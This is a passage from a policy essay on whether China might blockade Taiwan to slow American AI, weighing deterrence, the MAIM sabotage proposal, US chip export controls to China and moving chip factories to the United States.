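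The sanctions in the model are fairly mild. American tariffs on Chinese goods briefly reached 145% in 2025, nearly three times the level that Bloomberg Economics assumes for a blockade. Cutting Chinese banks off from the dollar system would do far more harm, but would also cost the countries imposing the sanctions more. Researchers at Duke University model sanctions by the United States alone separately from sanctions by a coalition. China trades so much with Europe and Japan that their participation could matter a great deal.

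By these estimates, a blockade would cost China nearly three times as large a share of its income as it would cost the United States, but it would probably narrow the gap between them in AI compute. Chinese leaders who cared mainly about growth would think this a very bad trade, while those who feared a permanent American lead in AI might accept the loss of income. That loss is also only one of the losses that count in the preventive-war test.

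Once a blockade has begun, escalating to war would add about two percentage points to China's economic loss but more than double America's. On these figures, Beijing would already have accepted most of its economic loss, while Washington would still have a strong economic reason to avoid escalating. The war estimate leaves out nuclear weapons and attacks on either country's homeland, so war could add far more to China's loss. America's losses could also be larger, because the estimates do not count a cut-off of Chinese rare earths or a market crash as severe as the end of the AI boom might bring.

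American officials sometimes draw attention to this weakness. At Davos in January 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its factories would be "an economic apocalypse", according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Such a warning might persuade companies to find other suppliers, but Beijing also learns from it how much leverage it would have.

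### Staying below the threshold

Bloomberg Economics considers rising tension the most likely of its scenarios. That scenario includes Chinese attempts to control more of the waters and airspace around Taiwan, and it would cost China 0.6% of its income, about a fifteenth of the cost of the full blockade. A customs quarantine would cost China somewhere between the two, and Beijing could try to keep the cost near the lower figure.

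It is hard to make a credible threat of severe punishment for a small step. Chinese leaders would probably doubt, rightly, that the United States and its allies would freeze bank accounts or stop trade because a Chinese officer had asked a ship's captain for a form. Once China had established inspections, it could search a few more ships, then turn some away. At each step, foreign governments would have to decide whether to start an economic war over a slight change.

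A blockade might work largely because shipping companies choose to stay away. Hanacek and Richards draw this lesson in *Asymmetric Spending* from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, where a few attacks, some harassment and rising insurance costs were enough to disrupt traffic. It would be hard to say when such a blockade had begun. Eyck Freymann, whose book *Defending Taiwan* came out in April 2026, warns that Beijing could use this kind of pressure to force Taiwan into submission "without firing a shot", as Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026) reports.

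The same approach could slow American AI. If Chinese officials held every shipment of AI chips for three weeks of inspection, and American compute were doubling every nine months, the United States would have about 95% of the compute it would otherwise have had. If they instead refused a third of the shipments, it would have about 80% after a year. Neither loss seems likely to lead the United States to send its navy into the strait, although the second would help China considerably as it tries to catch up.

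Small penalties that allies had agreed in advance would be more believable than the threat of ruin. If Japan and the Netherlands announced, for example, that they would withhold a month of spare parts from Chinese chip factories for each month of inspections, China could work out what it would lose by continuing. The two countries would have to agree on what counted as an inspection regime and be willing to resume deliveries when it stopped.

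### Military denial

Deterrence by denial works only if Beijing believes the operation itself would fail. The number of troops needed makes an invasion daunting. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)*, an interview with McKinney and Harris, McKinney cites a 1944 American plan to take the island from Japan. The planners wanted three attackers for every defender, so they would have had to land nearly 300,000 men against 98,000 Japanese soldiers, and the Americans decided against it. Taiwan now has about 169,000 active troops, so by the same rule China would have to land half a million. If Taiwan could also turn its roughly 1.5 million former conscripts into a real reserve, China would need about five million, more than its armed forces have.

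Those numbers have little bearing on a blockade, because no Chinese soldier has to land. To be deterred, Beijing would have to believe that Taiwan could hold out by importing enough fuel to keep its power on. In the CSIS wargames, American escorts usually kept the power on unless China bombed the grid. Larger fuel stocks, a tougher grid and plans to requisition merchant ships would make Beijing more likely to believe Taiwan could hold out, without threatening anyone on the mainland.

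Defeating a blockade in this sense might not protect American AI, because Taiwan could survive for a year without giving in to Beijing while hardly any AI chips left the island. To keep American AI supplied, the United States would have to get fuel and memory chips into Taiwan and finished chips out. This is more feasible than it sounds, because a few aircraft or containers could carry a great many chips. But escort plans usually focus on helping Taiwan survive, and Chinese forces might concentrate on stopping the few flights and ships that carried chips.

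Timing is another difficulty. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, argue that Beijing used to have several reasons not to invade, each sufficient on its own. In the ChinaTalk interview, McKinney says that China's military modernisation began to produce results around 2014, while the American and Japanese responses will mostly arrive around 2030. Taiwan's reforms will also take time. Chinese planners can see those dates, and McKinney compares them with the German leaders of 1914, who expected Russia's army to be too strong for them by 1917.

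McKinney proposes adding defences every year instead of waiting for a few impressive weapons at the end of the decade. Mines, drones and mobile missiles suit this approach because Taiwan can buy them in batches. They would also threaten ships enforcing a blockade close to the island, but would be much less of a threat to ships waiting far out at sea.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

None of these deterrents addresses the fear of an American breakthrough in AI, which is supposed to make Beijing attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, addresses it by describing a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect their rivals to sabotage it. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

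If a country's rival builds a very powerful AI and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave other countries at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country behind in the AI race therefore has a reason to sabotage its rival's project either way, and they think it could do so fairly easily. They say the AI superpowers are already in this position.

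The AI could be frightening even if it could not overcome nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish complete dominance from "subnuclear dominance", which might come from a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, or from much better drones. China would then keep its nuclear deterrent but might lose any hope of taking Taiwan, the sort of limited loss that Fearon's argument about nuclear security allows for.

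To keep such a standoff stable, they want governments to explain how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside those centres. Their advice on Taiwan is simply to depend on it less by making high-end AI chips in the United States. They treat this as a matter of economic competitiveness, separate from deterrence.

Their two recommendations conflict slightly. If the US no longer needed Taiwan, China would find it harder to slow the US down without attacking something on American soil. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that sabotaging a single project is much safer than fighting over an island of 23 million people, so removing the island from the contest is a gain. That seems right as long as the sabotage works and stays limited.

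### Whether a blockade could be the sabotage

A blockade would be a poor way to sabotage American AI, although it would certainly interfere with it, and the escalation described in *Superintelligence Strategy* can end in wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI. A blockade would take months to have much effect and would hurt everyone who buys advanced chips, including many Chinese companies. Beijing could not deny responsibility or easily back down. The project that China feared might even be the last to suffer, because Washington could give it chips from other companies.

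Beijing would also have to warn that it would cut off Taiwan if American AI crossed some line, because a threat can restrain American companies only if they or their government know about it. Chinese leaders have made no such threat in public. A blockade without such a warning would be a preventive attack and could not have deterred anyone.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a related criticism of MAIM as a whole in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear powers hold back because they expect retaliation if they attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to attack first, to prevent something that has not happened yet, and this may start the war it wanted to avoid. One reply is that Hendrycks and colleagues claim only a resemblance to nuclear deterrence. Another is that a company whose training run failed for unknown reasons might start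 again without its government retaliating. The second reply works for covert sabotage but not for a blockade, which would be public and, in law, an act of war.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that countries could rely on sabotage to deter rivals as they rely on nuclear retaliation, because an attacker could not be sure of finding the right project or doing it lasting damage. A defender of MAIM might answer that a delay of a few months could be enough, and that the attacker could try again. A country might also hesitate to pursue an enormously expensive project that its rival had even a fair chance of ruining.

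Unlike sabotage, a blockade would not require Beijing to know which company was ahead or where it kept its models, because a chip shortage would eventually affect every company. Backup copies of a model could not replace the missing chips. If Chinese leaders agreed with Wildeford and Delaney that sabotage was unreliable, they might consider a blockade more seriously. So people who expect MAIM to work have less reason to worry about a blockade over AI than people who expect it to fail.

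### No clear line to draw

Deterrence is easier when both sides can recognise the forbidden act, as they usually can when an army crosses a border. No comparable event marks an AI lead, and the two governments may not agree on how large the lead is.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this in a table that separates straightforward technical problems from "wicked" ones, which have no clear boundaries and keep changing. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as straightforward, but defining the thresholds for escalation and watching a rival's projects as wicked. They expect intelligence agencies to do the watching.

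The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks the thresholds need much more work. David Abecassis argues in its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) that one likely red line, the moment when AI begins rapidly improving itself, is too vague and may come too late. The advance could be over before a rival had noticed it, debated it and acted. He wants earlier red lines and better monitoring. His objection is to the present version of MAIM, so a supporter could accept it and draw the line sooner.

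An earlier red line would suit a blockade better, because a chip shortage takes months to have much effect. China might object to any American project that used more than a certain amount of compute. But companies would soon pass that limit through ordinary growth. If the limit were double what the largest project uses today, that project would reach it in about nine months even if it grew only as fast as total American compute. Beijing would then have to decide whether to risk a war over chips the company would have bought anyway. If it did nothing, Washington would take its next warning less seriously.

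A later line is more believable because the danger would be plainer, but a blockade would achieve less by then. No obvious point between an early line and a late one gives Beijing both a convincing reason to act and enough time for the action to work. American companies might also cross a line that nobody had told them about, or Chinese leaders might believe a boastful press release and wrongly conclude that the line had been crossed. Inspections of data centres would help, but the two governments had announced none by December 2026.

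### When holding back looks worse

The threat of punishment also fails to deter a government that expects to suffer more by doing nothing, which is the logic of preventive war. Even a threat that stays just as severe and credible can stop working if the expected harm from waiting grows. A heavier threat might help, but a government that already fears for its survival may not believe anything could be worse.

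Harris calls the harm from waiting the "costs of restraint". He says in the ChinaTalk interview that these costs rise when American leaders describe Taiwan as a democratic outpost essential to the region's defence. Chinese officials may conclude that the United States will recognise an independent Taiwan within five or ten years unless they act. McCallion similarly warns that new American weapons and promises could persuade Beijing to strike before its chances get worse. This danger is real but easy to exaggerate, because leaving Taiwan weak would also give Beijing a reason to attack, since it would probably win.

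Thomas Schelling, the American economist and strategist, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to include a promise. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person expects not to be shot after stopping. For this reason, McKinney and Harris want Washington to leave peaceful unification possible in theory, and to make sure that backing down in a crisis would not have terrible consequences for China.

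Such promises concern Taiwan, and would do little to reassure a leader who feared American AI. When Donald Trump told Xi Jinping in November 2026 that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, he may have made waiting less risky for China with regard to Taiwan's status, but American companies were making it riskier with regard to AI. A promise not to exploit an AI lead would address that fear directly, but China would have few ways to hold a much stronger United States to it.

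Harris gives Israel as an example of restraint. In 2024 it responded to an Iranian attack without bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and he assumes its leaders felt sure enough that Israel would survive if it left them alone. Israel bombed the sites in June 2025. By then Iran's air defences were much weaker, and Israel's leaders said Iran was closer to a bomb.

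## The American dispute over selling AI chips to China

Export controls could make a blockade of Taiwan more or less likely. China has less to lose if TSMC's factories stop, because the controls already prevent it from buying TSMC's best chips. But they also leave China with less computing power to rely on during a long conflict. Americans have argued about the controls since 2022, though often over Huawei's sales or the AI race rather than Taiwan.

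### Giving China something to lose

The interdependence argument is that China has a reason to keep Taiwan's factories running if it relies on them. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and has lived in Taipei on and off for two decades, therefore thinks that cutting China off from TSMC puts Taiwan in danger. He first warned of this in 2020, when the US government barred Huawei from using TSMC. In Stratechery's *Chips and China*, published three weeks after the October 2022 controls, he asked what use TSMC would be to China if China could not get the most advanced chips. Econlib's *Unintended consequences of sanctions* took up the same warning.

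Thompson also worried about ordinary chips. China had 23% of the market for the oldest kinds in 2019, and he guessed that its share had since passed 35%, while the American share was 9% at most. If TSMC's factories stopped, American manufacturers might find basic chips harder to replace than advanced ones. He still doubted there would be a war, because the two economies had so much to lose.

In February 2025, Thompson proposed a plan in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. The United States would let Huawei and other Chinese companies order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best chips. It would stop selling China chipmaking machines, so that Chinese foundries fell further behind and more orders went to Taiwan. It would also subsidise factories at home until the country depended less on Taiwan. Thompson admits that the plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", and that a ban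 on machines might push China to develop its own.

He has a second reason for selling. China can wait while its military position improves each year, but it could not if the United States alone were about to have AI that transformed warfare. He argued in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026 that China's best move would then be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion. Selling chips to China would make it less likely that only the United States had such AI. This reason matters only if Chinese leaders fear a decisive American lead, but they could value a supply of good chips even if they did not expect such a lead.

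Chinese orders at TSMC would give Beijing a reason to keep the factories working, but not to let American customers have the chips, so they would not deter every kind of blockade. In a quarantine, Chinese officials inspecting each shipment could let Huawei's chips through and hold up Nvidia's. China would still risk losing Huawei's supply, but only if Washington responded by ordering TSMC to stop serving the company.

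### Keeping China on American technology

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, and David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, also wanted to sell chips to China. According to commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, as reported by Domino Theory, a publication that covers Taiwan, Huang told Trump that a complete ban would send all of China's chip spending to Huawei and help it catch up. Chinese companies would spend less on Huawei's chips, he argued, if they could buy better American ones. Sacks likewise told Bloomberg in July 2025 that he did not want to hand Huawei the entire Chinese market.

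This dependence argument is partly about software. Developers use Nvidia's CUDA to write programs for its chips, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes work. Huang wanted AI systems around the world to use American technology, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

Moving all of Nvidia's production to Arizona would not weaken Huang's argument, but it would defeat Thompson's, because China would no longer need Taiwan's factories for its Nvidia chips. Thompson would also let Huawei use TSMC, which would strengthen the competitor that Huang and Sacks wanted to hold back. Huang's argument works with older chips as long as they are better than Huawei's. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, expects Huawei to need until at least late 2027 to match the H200.

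Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects Huang's reasoning in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He thinks it matters little whose chip runs a model. He also thinks Nvidia faces little competition, since every AI developer is short of compute and China can make few chips, even low-quality ones. Huang also had an obvious commercial interest in selling. Domino Theory points out that Huang told American audiences AI would give superpowers to whoever led, but described China's uses of it as harmless.

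### The case for withholding chips

Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the Biden administration's controls as national security adviser, objects that if China's main problem is a lack of computing power, selling it powerful chips solves that problem. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that selling H200s was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he too has a commercial interest.

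Chips sold to China could affect Taiwan directly by helping the Chinese military. Domino Theory reports that a senior American official said DeepSeek appeared in more than 150 Chinese military procurement records. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026), a congressional committee found that over 30% of the chips Washington had licensed were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. A company on that list may use its chips only for civilian purposes, such as shopping recommendations. But better AI could help Chinese forces plan a blockade, which would make it more likely to succeed.

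Supporters of controls also doubt that sales would keep China dependent for long. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and it could use American chips to keep its AI companies growing while Chinese factories improved. China would then have a large stock of chips and its own supply, so it could withstand being cut off.

The sharpest disagreement is between Amodei and Thompson. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei hoped that controls might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful AI, and that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. Thompson thinks that prospect would make China attack TSMC. They largely agree about what successful controls could do for the United States, but disagree about how China would respond. One argument that supports Amodei's side is that nuclear weapons would protect China even from a much stronger rival, so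 it would have little reason to attack.

### What happened when Washington changed its mind

The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and decided to allow them again that July. Domino Theory reports that Chinese agencies began a campaign against the chip in late July, whereas Huang's view implied that Chinese companies would resume buying it and Huawei would lose orders. The internet regulator questioned Nvidia about security, the industry ministry asked Alibaba and Tencent why they needed H20s, and the planning agency urged more self-sufficiency. In November, Beijing banned American AI chips from state-funded data centres.

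Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had helped provoke this by saying on television that the United States wanted China addicted to inferior American chips. Stating that aim publicly made China less likely to become dependent on them.

Much the same happened with the H200, which Trump agreed to license in December 2025. Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special cases, such as university research. In May 2026, companies with American permission held off on buying the chips after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026). The Chinese government reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States so that Washington could take its 25% cut.

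Chinese companies wanted the chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) describes licence applications to supply companies with Chinese ties with more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips. Washington had approved about 880,000 of these by May. Alibaba accounted for roughly 950,000 of the chips requested. Huang was therefore right that his customers wanted the chips, though he was wrong, or at least too hopeful, about their government. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

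His supporters could answer that the offer came too late. After three years of controls, Beijing had good reason to think that Washington would cut off any supply China came to rely on. Steady sales from 2022 might have kept Huawei small. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues that the controls sped up China's work on chipmaking machines and that relaxing them may be the only way to slow that work. Beijing may also have refused the H20 to bargain for something better, as Domino Theory suggests, and Washington offered the H200 soon afterwards.

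Beijing pursued self-sufficiency regardless of what Washington sold, as supporters of controls had predicted. They also feared that sales would give China a great deal of compute, but so far the sales have not done so. Nvidia's H200 sales to China made up about 2% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, after which it stopped shipping them. Sales could have been much larger, since the applications were for 3.4 million chips, more than China's entire stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents, although some of the chips were probably for data centres outside China.

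Nobody has tried Thompson's plan. China could buy older Nvidia chips but not the best ones, few of the older chips arrived, and Huawei remained barred from TSMC. The best evidence on the TSMC part of his plan is Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026, which would give automatic licences to Chinese companies that sent designs to foreign foundries. Beijing seems more willing to rely on Taiwanese factories than on an American chip designer. That makes some sense, since a company that designs its own chip keeps its own software and has less reason to fear an American back door.

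### Whether Beijing treated Taiwan differently

The record up to the end of 2025 shows no pattern of Beijing increasing pressure on Taiwan after Washington tightened the chip controls and easing it after Washington relaxed them. One might expect such a pattern if access to chips restrained Beijing.

| American decision | Major Chinese exercises around Taiwan |
|---|---|
| First broad controls, October 2022 | The largest in decades came two months before; the next was in April 2023 |
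| H20 blocked, April 2025 | Strait Thunder 2025A ended about a week before |
| H20 allowed again, July 2025 | None until late December |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 began three weeks later |

Beijing showed little restraint in Justice Mission 2025, when Chinese forces fired live rockets into the zone just outside Taiwan's territorial waters and rehearsed keeping foreign forces away. But this does not show that selling chips emboldened Beijing, because the exercise came less than two weeks after Washington announced about $11 billion of arms sales to Taiwan. The other exercises in the table also match political events, such as Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit, more closely than chip policy.

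Chinese statements provide little more evidence of a connection between US chip restrictions and China's stance on Taiwan. The economist who said China must seize TSMC spoke in May 2022, five months before the United States imposed broad chip controls, although Huawei had already lost access to TSMC. When Xi Jinping warned Trump about conflict over Taiwan in May 2026, the United States was licensing sales of H200 chips to China. That November, Xi met Trump as planned, days after the United States restricted remote access to its chips.

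One message does mention Taiwan's chip industry. In October 2025, the day after Trump met Xi in South Korea, the Chinese embassy posted that a Chinese satellite network could observe Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters and eight factories. Domino Theory reads this as a hint of what Washington would risk by keeping the controls. That may be right, but the embassy addressed the message to Taiwanese "separatist forces", and the photograph of the island's most valuable industry could also have been meant to frighten them.

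### Why these cases settle so little

China has not blockaded Taiwan under either tight or loose chip controls, so we cannot compare how often it attacks under each. A few years without a blockade are weak evidence about such a rare event. Suppose the chance of a blockade is 2% a year without controls and 4% with them. Four years under controls would then pass without a blockade about 85% of the time, compared with 92% if controls made no difference. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after four such years, lower the probability that controls doubled the risk from 50% to 48%.

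Military exercises are more frequent, but they are a poor substitute. Beijing uses them to punish Taiwan and the United States for particular actions, and it could hold fewer of them while preparing for a blockade. They also take time to plan, so a drill three weeks after a chip decision may be unrelated to it.

Washington's decisions depend partly on Beijing's behaviour. An administration may tighten controls because it expects trouble over Taiwan, and relax them during a trade truce, when Beijing has other reasons to be calm. Controls and tension would then rise together even if neither caused the other. The policy changes were also brief. Washington reversed its H20 decision within about three months, and Chinese leaders deciding whether to rely on American chips would care more about the policy they expected in five years.

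### What a year of sales would change

American sales of AI chips would give China a reason not to blockade Taiwan, since a blockade would stop future deliveries. But China would keep the chips it had already bought, which would help it endure the cutoff.

Suppose China starts with 2 million H100-equivalents, Huawei adds 650,000 a year whatever happens, and American companies sell China a million H200s a year, each counted as one H100. A blockade stops these sales. The table shows what China would lose in the first year, in millions of H100-equivalents.

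| When the blockade begins | Stock that day | Stock a year later in peace | Stock a year later under blockade | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales made or expected | 2.0 | 2.65 | 2.65 | None |
| Sales about to start | 2.0 | 3.65 | 2.65 | 27% |
| After one year of sales | 3.65 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 19% |
| After three years of sales | 6.95 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 12% |

A year of sales gives China 38% more compute on the first day of a blockade (3.65 million chips instead of 2.65 million). If China expects the sales to continue, it also stands to lose the next year's million chips by starting a blockade. But if annual sales stay the same size, each delivery is a smaller share of China's growing stock, so the threat of losing it matters less. Washington could keep that share from falling only by selling more chips each year, or better ones, which would also make the stock grow faster.

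China would have the most to lose, relative to the chips it already owned, just before the first delivery. That is also when it would have the least reason to believe the American offer to sell them. Chips already delivered would make the offer more credible, but they would also help China get through a blockade of Taiwan.

Losing even a million AI chips a year would add little to what a blockade would cost China. At about $24,000 each, the chips would cost $24 billion, while Bloomberg Economics estimates that China would lose roughly $1.8 trillion from a year-long blockade. Losing the chips would add little more than 1% to that, or perhaps 7% if each chip were worth five times what China paid for it. The added loss could change Beijing's decision only if it was already close to acting.

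Thompson's other reason for selling is to calm China's fear of being left behind, which would take far more chips. If China had only Huawei's output, the American lead would grow from about 7:1 to 28:1 in two years of peace. Sales of a million H200s a year would hold the lead to about 17:1, which might not reassure China. Keeping it at about 7:1 would take nearly 5 million a year. TSMC could not easily make that many without supplying less to its American customers. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that customers had told him TSMC's output was the bottleneck for AI data centres.

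A larger Chinese stock of AI chips would also make a blockade more useful to Beijing. If China had an extra million chips when the blockade began, two years of blockade would reduce the American lead to about 5 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. Chip sales could therefore make a Chinese leader who feared American AI less desperate, but also increase what he could gain from a blockade.

Renting would avoid part of this problem. A Chinese company that uses chips in Malaysia or Singapore cannot bring them home, and it has something to lose because the data centre can close its account as soon as a blockade begins. Renting therefore gives China a larger stake in peace than any other way of supplying it with compute, while helping it least in a war. The threat to cut off access would depend on Washington and the host governments acting, but it is more credible than most threats because other customers would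 take the chips.

In November 2026 the US government restricted that kind of access but kept licensing H200s. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that week that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". For Taiwan's safety alone, it might have been better to allow the access and stop licensing H200s. But rented chips train Chinese models as well as chips in Shanghai would, so the rule makes more sense if the aim is to slow Chinese AI now.

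## The American dispute over chip factories, defending Taiwan and the pace of AI

People who fear the same blockade want different responses to it. Mike Gallagher, who imagined Beijing cutting off the chips in 2028, wants faster arms sales to Taiwan. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wants the chip factories moved to Arizona. Lyle Goldstein, a former professor at the US Naval War College, wants the United States to stay out of any war over the factories, and Matthew Rendall and his co-authors want Washington to stop treating AI as a race. All of them could agree that a two-year blockade would deprive the United States of about three-quarters of the compute it would otherwise have had. They disagree about how soon factories can move, whether an American threat to fight would deter Beijing, and how Chinese leaders would react to an American lead.

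### The warnings to chip companies

National security officials have privately briefed executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm in Washington and Silicon Valley. According to Jacobs, the officials said that China was planning to retake Taiwan, and that even a blockade could stop chip exports and cripple American technology companies. The industry also had its own classified study, which projected a shock on the scale of the Great Depression if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving. Despite these warnings, most of the big companies kept buying from Taiwan for years.

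The companies had an ordinary commercial reason not to move. A company that paid more for American chips would be at a disadvantage in every year without a blockade. If a blockade came, its rivals would suffer too, and many of its own suppliers would still be in Taiwan. Each company therefore gains less from moving than the country does, even if its executives fully believe the briefing.

The briefings are weak evidence of what Beijing intends, because officials gave them to persuade companies to change suppliers. Armed forces also plan for many wars they never start.

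Bessent has given this warning publicly several times. At Davos in January 2026 he said that Taiwan made 97% of high-end chips and called this "the single biggest threat to the world economy", according to Anews' *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy* (2026). He gave the same figure on CBS on 22 November and called the concentration a strategic vulnerability, according to 张 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Other sources put Taiwan's share nearer 90%.

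In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that he wanted the United States to rely less on foreign-controlled supplies of chips, critical minerals and medicines, but not to separate its economy from China's, according to IANS's *US must de-risk China trade* (2026). In remarks published by the U.S. Treasury, he argued that a country cannot "ignore strategic concentration, and expect to remain secure". One can accept that principle without any view of how China sees AI, because a large earthquake could also stop Taiwan's chip factories. Reshoring, which means moving chip production from Taiwan to the United States, is therefore easier to defend than most of the policies people draw from the blockade scenario.

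### Tariffs, investment and a memorandum

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States. Jacobs reports that Lutnick told executives to buy half their chips from American factories or pay 100% tariffs on imports that did not comply. The US government also took a 10% stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion of subsidies it had already promised the company.

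In January 2026 Trump imposed much narrower tariffs than Lutnick had threatened. He used a law that lets presidents tax imports on national security grounds to put a 25% tariff on a short list of advanced chips. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that he meant the tariff for imports that do not help build up the American technology industry. Many chips bound for American data centres could therefore avoid it, which protected the AI boom but put little pressure on Nvidia to leave Taiwan.

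A day after Trump signed the tariff order, the Commerce Department announced an agreement with Taiwan. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States (Jacobs says about $150 billion), and Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, Taiwanese chipmakers that build in America would get better tariff terms, depending on how much capacity they had planned and completed there. Building in Arizona could therefore make it cheaper for a company to export chips from Taiwan. The agreement doesn't require anyone to make less in Taiwan, so American dependence on Taiwan will fall only if output in the United States grows faster than demand.

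The official targets look out of reach. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations reports that Trump expects the United States to have 50% of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. She doubts that Taiwanese investments can expand fast enough, partly because of shortages of labour and water. Only about 30% of the plants TSMC is planning are abroad, so even its new capacity would fall short of Lutnick's 40% target.

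Broader tariffs might speed this up, but they would also make chips more expensive before American factories could replace them. Bucci (2026), in *Trump needs a smarter play on chip tariffs*, supports Trump's trade policy in general but warns that broad chip tariffs could raise defence costs, cause bottlenecks and give China an advantage. They could also slow AI considerably. Suppose American compute would normally grow 2.5-fold in a year and companies had a fixed budget for chips. A 100% tariff on every AI chip would halve the number they could buy, leaving the country after a year with 70% of the compute it would otherwise have had. A blockade that let through a tenth of new supply would leave 46%. Companies would probably find some extra money, so the tariff's real effect would be smaller, but it could still cause a fair part of the loss it was meant to prevent.

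The Trump administration has also treated supply chains as a matter for the security agencies. In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, it directed spy agencies to monitor key supply chains around the world, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s national security strategy wants spy agencies to watch world supply chains* (2025). In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11. Its aims include a "resilient, secure supply chain", according to Carahsoft's *National Security Memo/NSPM-11* (2026), a summary by a company that sells technology to the government.

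However, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mainly directs the security agencies to adopt AI faster, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* explains. Its recipients include the secretaries of state, war and energy, but not the commerce secretary, whose department negotiated the deal with Taiwan. The memorandum may affect which suppliers the agencies use, but Washington's plan for moving chip factories still consists mostly of tariffs and investment deals.

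In November, Bessent said the administration was trying to bring a large share of chip-making capacity home before Trump's term ended, according to 三立新聞網's *美財長再點名台灣！直言97%高階晶片在台是弱點 喊話產能回流美國*. CBS also asked him about Trump's claim that he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad. Bessent had not discussed it with Trump in detail but said he understood the worry about technology leaving the country. Such a ban would keep more of the installed chips in the United States, where a blockade cannot reach them, but the chips for new data centres would still come from Taiwan.

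### Whether moving the factories would leave Taiwan exposed

Many Taiwanese worry that Americans will care less about the island once they can make their own chips. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* states the premise behind this worry, that Taiwan's chip industry gives the United States a strong interest in the island's security. If so, each factory that opens in Arizona slightly weakens that interest. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons to encourage distrust of Washington, quotes Taiwanese internet users who say that the United States is hollowing Taiwan out. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied to Bessent that a strong Taiwanese industry was "absolutely not a risk".

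The usual reply is that if reshoring ended American AI's dependence on Taiwan, Beijing could not slow American AI by blockading the island. Both arguments can be right, because American chip factories would reduce what China gained from a blockade and might also reduce the chance that American forces would come to Taiwan's aid.

Suppose Chinese leaders value the harm a blockade would do to American AI at 10 points, and a war with the United States at minus 100. If factories outside Taiwan raised the surviving supply of new chips from 10% to 30% of normal, the American loss of compute after two years would fall from about 76% to 59%, and the harm would be worth perhaps 7.8 points to them. But if the chance of American intervention also fell by just over two percentage points, the drop in expected harm from war would offset this lost benefit, and a blockade would be as attractive as before.

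If Beijing has no interest in slowing American AI, new chip factories in the United States do nothing to discourage a blockade, and any decline in American willingness to defend Taiwan makes one more tempting. The objection to reshoring is therefore stronger if Beijing wants Taiwan for purely political reasons than if AI could drive it to act.

It is hard to tell how much the American commitment to Taiwan depends on chips. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act eight years before TSMC existed. In 1996, when Taiwanese chips mattered far less than they do now, Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island after China fired missiles into nearby waters. Those decisions suggest that Washington has other reasons to care about Taiwan. Judging by current construction plans, the United States will also still need Taiwan's factories well into the 2030s, so a sharp fall in interest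 seems unlikely soon. This is only moderately reassuring, because a fall of a few percentage points could cancel the benefit.

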